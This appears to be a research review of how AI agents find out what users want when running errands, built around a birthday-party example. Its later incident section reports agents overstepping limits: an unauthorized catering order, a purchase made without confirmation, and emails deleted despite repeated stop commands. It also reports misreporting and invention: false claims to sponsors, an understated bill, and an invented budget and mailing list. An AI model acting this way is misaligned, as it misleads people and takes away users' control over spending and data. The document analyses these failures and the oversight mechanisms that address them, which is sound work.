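The test is stricter than most conversations because the simulated person answers only questions about a specific object. "Any other constraints?" gets no useful answer, though the birthday user might well reply to it with "Oh, my grandmother can't do steps". Tang and colleagues ban such questions because a single one could reveal every fact at once. The test also covers only settled facts that the person already knows, such as a closed kitchen, so it doesn't measure how well agents help someone decide on a layout.

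Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the user in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would fix it. A standard simulated user held the fact back in only 7% of its replies to wrong plans. This matters for REVOIR's result on corrections, because "No, that won't work" is quick to write but gives the agent much less information than a simulated user usually would. The final plans were only slightly worse with people, perhaps because the agent had two more attempts. For their main results, the researchers built a simulated user that held facts back about as often as the participants did.

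### Questions that pay off on later errands

All these tests measure an answer's value only for the current task, but an agent that books somebody's flights all year can reuse an answer. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seat preference. If asking carries a penalty of 0.15 and knowing the answer adds 0.05 per flight, the question isn't worth asking for one flight. Over four flights the answer adds 0.20, so the agent should ask once and remember.

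Their method has a language model identify preferences the agent doesn't know and predict what kinds of tasks will come up. It estimates the gain from each answer by solving sample tasks with and without it. It then multiplies that gain by the number of times the answer is expected to be used, and subtracts penalties for the user's effort and for revealing private information. They tested the method on 180 simulated users, each with 27 attributes, over a series of travel, dining, shopping, scheduling and work tasks.

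Over 20 tasks, about a third of the preferences worth asking about were like the seat, worth a question only because the answer could be reused in later tasks. An agent that considered one task at a time learned 5% of these, and the new method learned 80%. Across all users, though, the new method scored only slightly higher than the one-task agent after ten tasks (6.76 versus 6.66, after deductions), a difference that could be due to chance. Among users who had preferences like the seat, the advantage after 20 tasks was larger and unlikely to be due to chance.

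The new method probably asks too many questions. Wang and colleagues also calculated the best choices for a planner given every answer and every future task. That planner acquired only 45% of the preferences that depended on reuse, and it never needed to ask about one before the first task that used it. An agent can therefore wait until the user books a flight before asking about seats, as long as it considers later flights when deciding whether to ask.

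The method labels preferences as stable, semi-stable or ephemeral and favors reusable ones when choosing what to consider. But the label doesn't reduce a preference's estimated value, and each simulated user keeps the same preferences throughout. A modest chance of change can reverse the decision to ask. If the seat preference has an 80% chance of surviving from each flight to the next, the answer is worth about 0.148 in total over four flights, just under the 0.15 penalty for asking. Even that figure assumes the agent notices when the preference has lapsed and doesn't keep booking the wrong seat.

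Some of what the birthday user says will clearly apply to later parties, such as that their uncle can't eat shellfish. The £800 limit applies only to this one. The wish for one long table is harder to classify, because it may have come from a photograph of this garden. The agent could reasonably store that wish with its date, the occasion and how it arose, and suggest a long table in a draft plan for the next party, but it should check before hiring one. Guests' medical details need a stricter rule, because sparing the user a question later may not justify keeping someone's private information without their consent.

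### Assumed costs and reversible mistakes

Wang and colleagues' results also depend on the penalties they set for asking. In their test, an agent that asked about everything got the best task results, but after penalties it scored 4.92, compared with 6.29 for an agent that never asked. If the penalties for effort and privacy were 60% lower, the agent that asked about everything would score higher. In ADAPT, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set a very small penalty, so that asking 20 questions lowered the score only as much as a one-percentage-point drop in satisfied preferences. None of these figures comes from observing people answer questions during a busy week.

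The tests also put little weight on steps that an agent can't undo. REVOIR's question-answering test penalizes words, so when a user corrects a wrong answer, the only penalty is for the reading and writing. In ADAPT, REVOIR asks all its questions before it starts cooking and can't pause halfway to check. The action tasks in PersonaCUABench run on replicas, so no real person receives a mistaken job offer, and the pass-or-fail check gives zero both for sending the wrong offer and for sending none. Ask2Decide comes closest to a real commitment because its main score treats the first plan as the one that goes ahead, but an impossible delivery route loses only one point and affects no real customer.

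## Studies of people planning with human and AI help

Human travel agents have long turned vague requests into bookings. Sun and colleagues asked nine travel agents, with 2 to more than 40 years of experience, to talk through a plan they had made for a client. They also asked eight travelers to describe a recent trip and then try two AI tools, Google's Gemini chatbot and Tripadvisor's trip planner, for about half an hour each. Because the AI sessions took place in the summer of 2024 with travelers who had never planned a trip with AI, the study is better evidence of how skilled people plan than of what current AI can do.

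### How travel agents find out what clients want

Some travel agents start with a form, but clients often ignore it or leave parts blank, and the agents learn more by talking to them. One agent asks new clients about their most memorable travel experience. If a client describes an unusual dinner in Paris, she concludes that food matters a lot to them. She is still inferring preferences from past behavior, but the client has picked out what mattered, which a list of old bookings wouldn't show. An AI agent planning the birthday could similarly ask which family party people still talk about.

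Travel agents also ask what clients mean by ordinary words. When a client says they like hiking, one agent asks whether they mean an easy paved path or a dirt trail through the mountains. Travelers planning by themselves use examples to make their preferences just as precise. A mother looking for child-friendly restaurants ruled one out because a reviewer called it the noisiest they had ever been to, and she thought it would probably scare her child.

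Some wishes are clear but rest on a mistake. One travel agent has clients who want to visit the Maldives but have only four days, most of which they would spend flying. Another had a group who bought tickets to Paris during the 2024 Olympics and expected to go sightseeing as usual. The travel agents told these clients what was wrong and suggested alternatives, since asking more about their tastes wouldn't have helped.

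Timing matters as well as importance when ranking wishes. One travel agent settles whatever may sell out or go up in price before finishing the rest of the itinerary. Travelers tend to start with what they most look forward to and fit other things around it. Following either habit, the birthday agent would put a hold on the hall before discussing napkins. For groups, one travel agent prepares optional activities so that nobody has to do everything together. A party could have dancing in the hall and chairs in a side room, so the user doesn't have to choose between the cousins and the grandmother.

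If a client cares about the spa, the same travel agent replaces the hotel's meeting room photograph in her proposal with one of the spa. This shows the client why the agent chose the hotel, but someone who earned more from that hotel could use the same method to sell it.

These are the travel agents' own accounts, and the researchers invited agents with good online reviews. Nobody checked whether the agents' methods made clients enjoy their trips more. The interviews give designers techniques to try but don't show which ones work.

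### AI tools that went straight to the itinerary

The AI tools asked much less and produced plans much sooner. When one traveler was planning a trip around a conference, Gemini scheduled leisure activities during the conference hours. Another asked to stay in the north of an unfamiliar place and to see a waterfall that turned out to be in the south. Gemini included the waterfall without mentioning the conflict. A third expressed a general interest in museums and got four museum visits in three days.

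Tripadvisor did ask about interests, but only through broad categories. A traveler who chose "nature" got suggestions that didn't match his idea of it, possibly because the site's category included beaches. Another traveler worried that her first keywords had fixed the whole plan, and wondered whether she would have to start again if she thought of something else.

The summaries saved work, which one traveler appreciated, but they also removed chances to discover something. Another traveler learned from an ordinary Google search that the destination had a famous zoo, which Gemini's answers hadn't included. One woman browsing ideas for Japan saw a picture of red maple leaves and then looked for places that would still have autumn color when she arrived. If a tool had asked for her interests at the start and planned from those, she might never have thought of autumn leaves.

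A current model would probably notice that a waterfall is in the wrong half of the region. But it may not ask enough questions, since most models asked few in PersonaCUABench.

### Telling the AI or showing it

Clients say what they want when they fill in a form, and describe what they chose and liked when asked about past trips. Ellis and Huang compared what people say with what they choose in an experiment with 267 adults in the United States. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose lotteries for them. Afterward, they made 13 more choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would use these to check the AI. Any of the choices, including the AI's, could determine their bonus, so people had a reason to take care.

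Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted the second set of choices from different kinds of information.

| What the AI knew about the person | Choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

People are alike enough that the AI did fairly well knowing nothing about them. The written instructions improved on that by 6 percentage points, and the choices improved on it by 9. Two difficult choices were enough to match the instructions, but two easy ones helped less, probably because nearly everyone makes easy choices the same way.

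The instructions Claude wrote did almost as well as the choices themselves, so words can convey these preferences, but people had trouble finding the right ones. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's, and used words such as "highest" and "chance" where Claude wrote about expected value. An agent could watch a few choices, write down what they seem to imply and let the user correct it. The quality of that summary depends on the model, though. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its summaries predicted no better than people's own instructions.

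Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. The advantage of choices was largest for people whose decisions don't fit the standard model of expected utility. For example, someone might take a certain prize over an 80% chance of a bigger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair of chances is the first pair divided by four, so a person who maximized expected utility wouldn't switch. The researchers looked for up to four such switches per person. Among people with none, the two methods did about equally well. With each additional switch, predictions from instructions were 4.1 points less accurate, and predictions from choices were 2.6 points less accurate. Instructions may lose more accuracy because these people have more to explain.

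People were also poor at telling which method suited them. When they had to pick one of the two AIs to choose for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not clearly better than chance. An agent that asks "Would you rather tell me or show me?" may therefore get a confident but not very useful answer. It could instead predict a few of the user's choices with each method and see which works better.

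The experiment favors showing preferences over stating them in two ways that matter for errands. It scored the AI on predicting choices, and it gave the AI earlier choices of almost the same kind. The user planning a birthday hasn't already chosen between 13 similar parties. Some wishes are also much quicker to convey in words. A user can say in one sentence that their uncle can't eat shellfish, while an agent might need to see him refuse it many times to work that out.

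A user's instructions can also conflict with their past choices, as when someone says "keep it cheap" after giving three expensive parties. When the models had both and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The user's choice of model could therefore affect whether their instructions or their past choices count for more, probably without the user knowing.

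### Letting the AI interview the user

An agent can help people find the right words by asking questions. In an earlier experiment, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, gave 388 people up to five minutes to convey their views on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some people wrote a description. Others answered one of three kinds of questions from GPT-4: open-ended, yes-or-no, or about examples it had made up. For the articles, two more groups labeled real examples. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from their earlier responses.

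The researchers call the interview method GATE. Its open-ended questions did better than written descriptions in the tasks about articles and email addresses, and about as well in the task about stealing bread. The main score rewarded learning quickly, and the differences were less clear by the end of the five minutes, so much of the benefit may come from getting useful information sooner. People generally found the interviews no more tiring than writing, and often less so, particularly when they only had to say yes or no or react to an example.

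People who wrote descriptions tended to overestimate how much they had covered. For articles, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterward. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. The birthday user may similarly think their request is complete until they notice that the draft invitation has no end time.

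The interviews didn't seem to change what people wanted. For each test case, about the same share of people said yes whether they had answered questions or written alone. That is reassuring, but comparing averages would miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out. The interviewer also wasn't trying to sell anything, so the result may not apply to one that is.

Some interviews went badly. In a further test with Mixtral, an open-weight model, one person mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and the model kept asking about it. When they asked to talk about running instead, the model asked whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies. An agent could annoy a user in the same way if it kept returning to a garden mentioned in the first message.

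Researchers have since compared GATE with newer methods, though not in a direct replication. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) had 30 people aged 18 to 30 try three methods on kitchen decisions, such as which drink to bring. Their own method, CLIPR, turns the user's answers into a short list of rules, such as always serving drinks cold, and asks more questions if its choices start going wrong. GATE works from the raw conversation. On cases similar to the examples used to prepare the questions, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time and GATE 69.5%. On less familiar cases, the scores were 87.3% and 85.3%, a difference too small to show which method was better.

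CLIPR had the advantage of feedback along the way, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Nobody in the study wrote instructions unaided, so it doesn't show whether interviews work better than written instructions. Still, a list of rules is practical for errands because a user can read it and cross one out. But users may not catch every error. Nearly all the participants agreed that CLIPR's rules represented them accurately, even though CLIPR made the wrong choice about one time in seven.

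A longer interview may not close that gap. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested one-hour interviews with 46 people against 25 decisions about difficult dilemmas. According to its subtitle, interviews "elicit traits, not decision policies". After an hour, an agent might know that the user is sociable, generous and close to their sister, but not whether they would pay £200 to save the guests a long drive, so it would do better to ask about that directly.

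### Plans that people like and plans that help

An agent could also skip the interview, draft two plans and ask which one the user prefers. Companies commonly train language models on comparisons like this. Balepur and colleagues used an interface called Planorama to test whether people pick the plan that will help them. For each mathematics or trivia question, participants saw two plans and said which they expected to be more useful. They then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to find the answer, with a calculator or web search. The 126 participants made 5,584 comparisons and followed a plan 4,388 times.

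The researchers judged each plan by how accurately and quickly people solved the question with it, after adjusting for differences in skill. The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the mathematics questions and about 56% of the trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Each plan had only about seven attempts on average, so the researchers must have misjudged some of the closer pairs, which would push these figures toward 50%. In a comparison that avoids this problem, people did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had preferred, so they weren't picking what suited them personally either. GPT-4o was hardly better than people at picking the helpful plan, at 59% for mathematics and 56% for trivia.

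People tended to like short plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. They also couldn't foresee what would go wrong. They preferred a plan to look for a director's "biggest box office hit", which sounded more specific, over one to look for his major films. But when five people typed that phrase into the search tool, they got an irrelevant page. In a basketball problem, most people preferred the plan that used a familiar method, but only 30% of those who followed it got the answer right on the first attempt, compared with 100% of those who followed the other plan.

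A draft party plan can hide the same kind of flaw. A schedule in which the caterer arrives at six and the guests at half past looks neat, but it doesn't show whether the hall's oven can heat food for 20 people in half an hour. If the user replies "looks great!", the agent has learned very little about the oven, and should call the hall so that any problem comes up before the party.

But a plan for answering a trivia question doesn't need to be charming, while enjoying the party is much of the point of the birthday. If the user loves the idea of one long table, that is evidence in its favor. A user's approval of a draft is therefore better evidence on matters of taste than on whether the plan will work. An agent trained only on approved drafts might learn to write short, familiar plans that echo the user's request.

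Someone testing an agent could ask for the user's opinion and also record whether the food was hot, how much everything cost and whether anyone missed the last train. These facts shouldn't replace the user's opinion, because an agent could get everyone home by ten, well fed and under budget, and still have organized a dull party. Balepur and colleagues also warn that optimizing only for what helps people would be paternalistic.

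### Rehearsing with invented replies

Users can practice for problems that come up only once other people get involved. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that invites speakers to a seminar series and assigns them dates. Before the agent contacts real people, the user describes the invitees and a language model plays them. One professor might answer only after three reminders, while another might ask to speak over Zoom. The agent proposes each step and drafts the emails, and the user can approve or change them.

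When a reply raises something the user's rules don't cover, the agent stops and asks, and the answer becomes a new rule. By the end of the rehearsal, the user has a set of rules, some email templates and a list of "stop hooks", which are situations where the agent must check back before continuing. In a separate test with 100 messages, the system was right 93% of the time about whether a message needed the user's attention, so a user who relied on it completely could miss some that did.

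Ten people, all daily users of AI tools, tried the system in two sessions. They rated how comfortable they were letting an AI do various jobs, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rose from 4.7 to 6.5 for deciding the next step each day, and from about 2.7 to 4.6 for writing and sending the first invitations. For sending clarifications without approval, it rose only from 3.0 to 3.9, and the second session made no difference. One participant explained that these emails usually concern something outside the plan. Requiring approval for them is sensible, because the agent is likely to be guessing and can't take back an email.

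Participants' willingness to let similar systems act for them rose from 3.2 to 5.0, while their opinion of how reliable AI is hardly changed. Long and colleagues think having more control made people readier to delegate, but more comfort doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Participants may also have got used to the system and become less careful. One participant said the warnings had led them to skim everything else. The study had no group that used the agent without rehearsing, so it can't separate the effect of rehearsal from that of practice.

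Two organizers then used the system for three real events, after rehearsing with the real invitees' names. One of them used it for two seminar series, inviting 10 speakers for the first and 11 for the second. While rehearsing, she remembered facts she hadn't thought to give the agent, such as that one invitee still believed the seminar was on Fridays, when it had moved to Thursdays. For the second series, she changed her reminder rule from every two working days to every four because she had seen how slowly senior professors reply. She also borrowed a friendly phrase from one invitee's New Year message for her reply, but chose not to save it as a template because it belonged to that exchange. An agent that learned from every edit might have used the phrase with other invitees too.

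Her first rehearsal took five meetings over four days, partly because the researchers were still fixing the system. That might be worthwhile for a seminar series that runs every term, but probably not for one birthday. A shorter version could work. Before sending 20 invitations, the agent could show the user a few invented replies, such as a guest who wants to bring two children, a cousin who will come only if his former wife doesn't, and an old friend who can't afford the train. For each one, the user could give the agent a rule or tell it to ask. The model may miss some problems, so the user should also be able to add replies based on what they know about the family.

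### Short sessions and small stakes

Hardly anyone in these studies had to live with a bad plan. The lottery experiment took 27 minutes on average and paid about $12. The GATE interviews lasted five minutes, and the worst result was a poor prediction about an article. With so little to lose, people may have written shorter instructions than they would for a wedding or an expensive trip. More effort might narrow the gap between telling and showing, but higher stakes could also make people write what they think they ought to want. The speaker invitations are the main exception, since a clumsy email to a senior professor could damage a student's career, but only two people sent them.

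We can learn little from these volunteers, or from the people who tried DiscoverLLM, about how many questions a busy user would tolerate. Most sessions also gave the volunteers little time to change their minds. Many participants were young or used AI every day, so the results may not hold for older people or those who use AI less often.

A better experiment would randomly assign people planning real parties to different kinds of agent, such as one that asks questions and one that shows drafts, then ask the hosts and guests about the party a week later. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of satisfied hosts would take about 360 parties with each kind of agent.

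## What agents have done on real errands

On April 1, 2026, about 50 people came to a party in Manchester organized by Gaskell, an AI agent. Gaskell runs on OpenClaw, a program that gives an agent access to someone's email, calendar and other accounts so it can act for them. The party was a free meetup for people interested in OpenClaw, with several talks and a session where guests could ask Gaskell questions. The event's website, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), describes it as "organised and co-ordinated entirely by Gaskell". The Guardian's report is more useful because it covers what nearly went wrong.

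Gaskell's operators presumably wanted a well-attended meetup, and finding sponsors helped with that. The website names three, including the hotel that hosted the event. But Gaskell also told potential sponsors that the press was interested. A journalist's inquiry about the event was not a promise to cover it, and some of what Gaskell told sponsors was false. Before sending the first email, which it couldn't take back, Gaskell should have asked the journalist what it could pass on and asked its operators whether they wanted to attract sponsors this way.

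The catering began when a different person, a journalist, raised the possibility of food. Gaskell ordered £1,426.20 worth, or about £28.50 for each person who eventually came. The idea was reasonable, since the event ran from five to nine in the evening and the published program mentions drinks but no food. Gaskell may have been right about what the guests would want, but it was wrong to act as though a journalist could approve the spending. It could have asked the caterer for a quote, without committing anyone to an order, and then checked with whoever would have to pay.

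The order failed, and the operators avoided the bill, because Gaskell had no payment card. Nothing in The Guardian's account suggests that the agent would otherwise have stopped to ask.

### Twenty-three guests in a park

An earlier event shows how much help such agents needed in 2025. In the AI Village, a project run by the group AI Digest, agents based on several companies' models each have a computer, internet access and a group chat that the public can join. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how four of them set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. On June 18, 2025, 23 people met in a San Francisco park to hear it.

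The agents had trouble finding a venue. OpenAI's o3 invented a budget, and the others treated it as real. One of the Claude models negotiated with a venue by email before finding out that the venue cost $7,500. Over 26 days, the agents sent venues a total of eight emails. The organizers finally asked them to give up and choose a park. Then o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people, and all the agents spent four days looking for it, although several humans told them it had never existed.

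People also supplied much of what the agents lacked. Visitors to the chat reminded the agents that they had no money and pointed out that they could book a library room online. A volunteer presented the story at the event. One agent tried to order pizza for the guests, but the pizza they ate came from a nearby running group that happened to have some left over.

The agents chose this goal themselves, after the organizers hinted that a story alone was unambitious. They therefore had no user whose unstated wishes they could get wrong, and nobody particularly needed 100 guests. For a birthday with a guest list of 20, the same proportion would be four or five people. The event is better evidence of how agents carry out a plan than of how they learn what someone wants. Gaskell drew about twice as many people, but the city, audience and kind of event were different, so the comparison can't show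 how much agents improved in the nine months between.

Both events raise the question of whose suggestions an agent should act on. The visitor who mentioned online booking saved the Village agents some work, while others asked them to send emails about budgies or look at pictures of cats. An agent planning the birthday will hear from guests, caterers and a hall manager, any of whom may suggest something that sounds helpful. It can pass these suggestions to the user, but a cousin's message saying "you should get a band" doesn't authorize it to spend £350 on one.

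### Eggs and an inbox

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes an early 2025 test of Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used its own web browser. The columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave Operator his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered." It found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to the delivery service Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later he learned from a phone alert that Operator had bought a dozen eggs.

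The eggs cost $13.19. Delivery, service and bag fees, a priority charge and a tip brought the total to $31.43, though Operator reported $19.68. Fowler had logged in to the delivery services so that Operator could search them, and hadn't thought about the credit cards he had saved there. Those cards gave Operator a way to pay, which Gaskell lacked.

Someone in a hurry might read Fowler's request as an order for eggs, but OpenAI had told Operator to get confirmation before any purchase, which should have protected him from a misreading. OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. Operator stopped to ask for things so often that Fowler counted this among its biggest limitations, but it mostly asked for passwords and other details it needed to continue. It could complete the purchase without asking him because the website already had his card.

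The instruction in the second case was much harder to misunderstand. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway, hundreds of them according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

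The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account and described her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:01 p.m. she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told the agent to stop, and at 6:03 she told it again in capitals. It kept executing commands, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. She said her large inbox had triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep working. Her instruction to wait was lost in the process.

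Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it behaved well. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that she called moving on to her real inbox a "rookie mistake". A rehearsal like the one in the seminar study can reveal wishes a user forgot to mention, but a short one can't reveal a fault that appears only in long conversations. The birthday agent might follow "don't tell my sister" for the first week and break it in the third, after 200 emails about food and parking.

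The screenshot also shows the agent working from a list of emails to keep, so it still had some idea of what Yue wanted to save after it had lost the rule that she would decide.

| Case | What the agent had to go on | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester catering | A journalist's idea, with no approval from whoever would pay | Placed an order |
| AI Village venue | No budget | Invented one |
| Eggs | A request to find eggs and a rule to confirm purchases | Bought them without asking |
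| Inbox | An instruction to wait for approval | Deleted emails, even after the user told it to stop |

In the first two cases, the agent lacked information that a person could have given it, and one question would probably have been enough to get it. In the last two, the agent already had the answer. Yue had stated the wish that mattered, so better questions, photographs or weights wouldn't have saved her emails. OpenAI made a similar distinction in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec between an assistant that pursues the wrong goal, because it misunderstood the task or a third party misled it, and one that understands the task but makes mistakes in carrying it out.

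Account permissions and spending limits help with failures of the second kind because they still apply if the agent loses track of the user's rule. Yue could have given the agent permission to read emails but not delete them. Fowler could have used an account with no saved card. The birthday user could give the agent a prepaid card with £100 on it, enough for a small deposit, and add more after approving a venue. Such limits also make the agent less useful, because an agent without a card can't book the hall's last free Saturday while the user is asleep.

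These stories show in some detail how such failures happen, but not how often. Fowler was testing Operator to write about it, and in the same week it booked a restaurant and changed a privacy setting without trouble. Yue's post had nearly 10 million views, but someone whose agent waits for approval before deleting anything has no reason to post about it. Operator was also one of the first agents of its kind, so its mistakes are a poor guide to how a current agent would handle the same request.

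### How people supervise a coding agent

Companies that run agents can count ordinary sessions as well as memorable ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn this off.

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around 10 times. (A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.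 Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its reasons bear on errands:

| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
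| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Showing options was thus much more common than asking what a vague request meant. When people interrupted, the most common reason was to correct the agent or supply missing technical details (32%). In 5% of cases, they wanted to change the requirements partway through. Some real users do change their minds, then, while the simulated shoppers in CoShop never do. These figures can't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments, because Claude itself sorted the reasons and nobody asked the users whether the questions were worth answering.

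In separate data from businesses and developers who build on Claude, 0.8% of the agents' actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Because an agent takes many small steps, even a rate this low can include an action with large consequences. If the birthday agent reads 124 web pages and messages and then pays one nonrefundable deposit, 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, but that deposit could determine how the whole party turns out.

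Nearly half of those actions were in software engineering, where supervision is unusually easy. A programmer can run the code, see that it fails and restore yesterday's version, but a host has to stop an agent before it sends the invitations. Yue was watching her agent and tried to interrupt it three times in about two minutes, but she couldn't stop it from her phone.

### Why more requests can mean less oversight

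Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that an agent is safest when it asks for approval before every action. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading the requests, since most of the commands were probably harmless. The company therefore ran a test in which the correct response was to deny the request.

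An outside firm paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Suppose one approval request in 200 matters. A user who approves them all without reading will be right 199 times, save a lot of effort and see no sign of a problem until the one that matters. Each harmless request gives the user another reason to stop reading. If an agent asks the birthday user to approve opening the caterer's website, comparing two menus and saving a draft, it uses up attention the user will need for the deposit.

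More approval requests can also shift blame to the user without adding safety. Ahmed reports that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, used the phrase "accountability laundering" for companies that blame the algorithm when something goes wrong. If a user approves a fiftieth request without reading it and the agent pays the wrong hall, the company can instead blame the user for agreeing.

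Anthropic's alternative is an automatic check, called auto mode, that lets safe actions through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People refused only six of the commands it let through, so using both would have stopped 943. In October 2026, the company announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on several paid plans, which will bring the approach to people who don't write software.

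Anthropic was promoting its own product, and its testers, who worked in a test environment, may have been less careful than people with their own files at risk. Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries more about instructions that attackers hide in web pages and emails, and a birthday agent reads a lot of both.

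An automatic check also catches some mistakes better than others. It could stop an agent from emptying an inbox, because that looks destructive whoever the user is. But a £200 deposit on the hall looks the same whether the user would love the hall or hate it. The check can compare the payment only with what the user has told the agent, which doesn't help if the user hasn't formed a preference yet.

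Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may simply contain more to object to, but users are also in a good position to judge whether a plan matches what they want, whereas a permission request often requires them to judge whether a line of code is safe. For the birthday, this favors asking the user to approve a venue and a rough budget early, then asking again only before steps that are hard to undo. Most of the testers who saw the dangerous command early still approved it, so asking less often won't help much if people can't tell what they are approving. The second request should therefore give the amount, the date and the refund terms in plain words.

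### What the developers' rules ask for

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec now has five underlying values, and OpenAI calls the first, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach.

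A new part of that section, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's view of what someone wants (summarized in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). An agent with a memory has more evidence about what a user wants from an errand, but also more chances to infer wrongly. Under the revision, models should also help people understand and choose for themselves, which suits a user who has no view on the layout yet.

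Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the old one. He objects that many of the new examples have several reasons that support the same answer, so a model can't learn from them what to do when reasons conflict. Errands often produce such conflicts. For example, an agent booking a hall may have to pay a deposit by midnight or lose the date, after the user has written "just sort it out" and gone to bed. The user's wish to be left alone then conflicts with the rule about checking before consequential steps.

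In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic addresses the same problem by asking Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For the birthday, booking the Wednesday set lunch would be too literal, and ordering a band because a cousin suggested one would be too liberal. On longer tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask questions without stopping work, or make choices that are easy to reverse. Anthropic thinks pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. This is close to what the theory of asking recommends, though the constitution leaves the weighing to the model's judgment instead of giving a formula.

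Both companies acknowledge a gap between these documents and what their models do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic warns that training models is difficult. For example, the rule requiring confirmation already existed when Operator bought the eggs. OpenAI still relies on such a rule. According to AARP, the American organization for older people, ChatGPT's agent should ask permission before making a purchase or sending an email, and should refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers.

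### Limits set by other companies

Some errands also fail because a business's rules or security checks keep agents out. United Airlines bans AI agents from booking its flights, so an agent can't book one even if it knows exactly which seat, departure time and fare the traveler wants. In the AI Village, an invitation service blocked o3 by requiring verification by text message. Tests meant to keep out automated programs stopped most of the agents from opening some accounts, and the Claude models tended to hesitate before declaring themselves "not a robot".

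Businesses set these limits for their own reasons, so the limits may not protect users where they most need it. The Village agents couldn't open some free accounts, while Operator could spend $31.43 because Instacart had a card on file. An agent should find out about such limits before it promises anything. If the birthday user's brother is flying in on United, the agent can compare flights and recommend one, but he will have to book it himself, which gives him a last chance to notice if it lands after the party starts.
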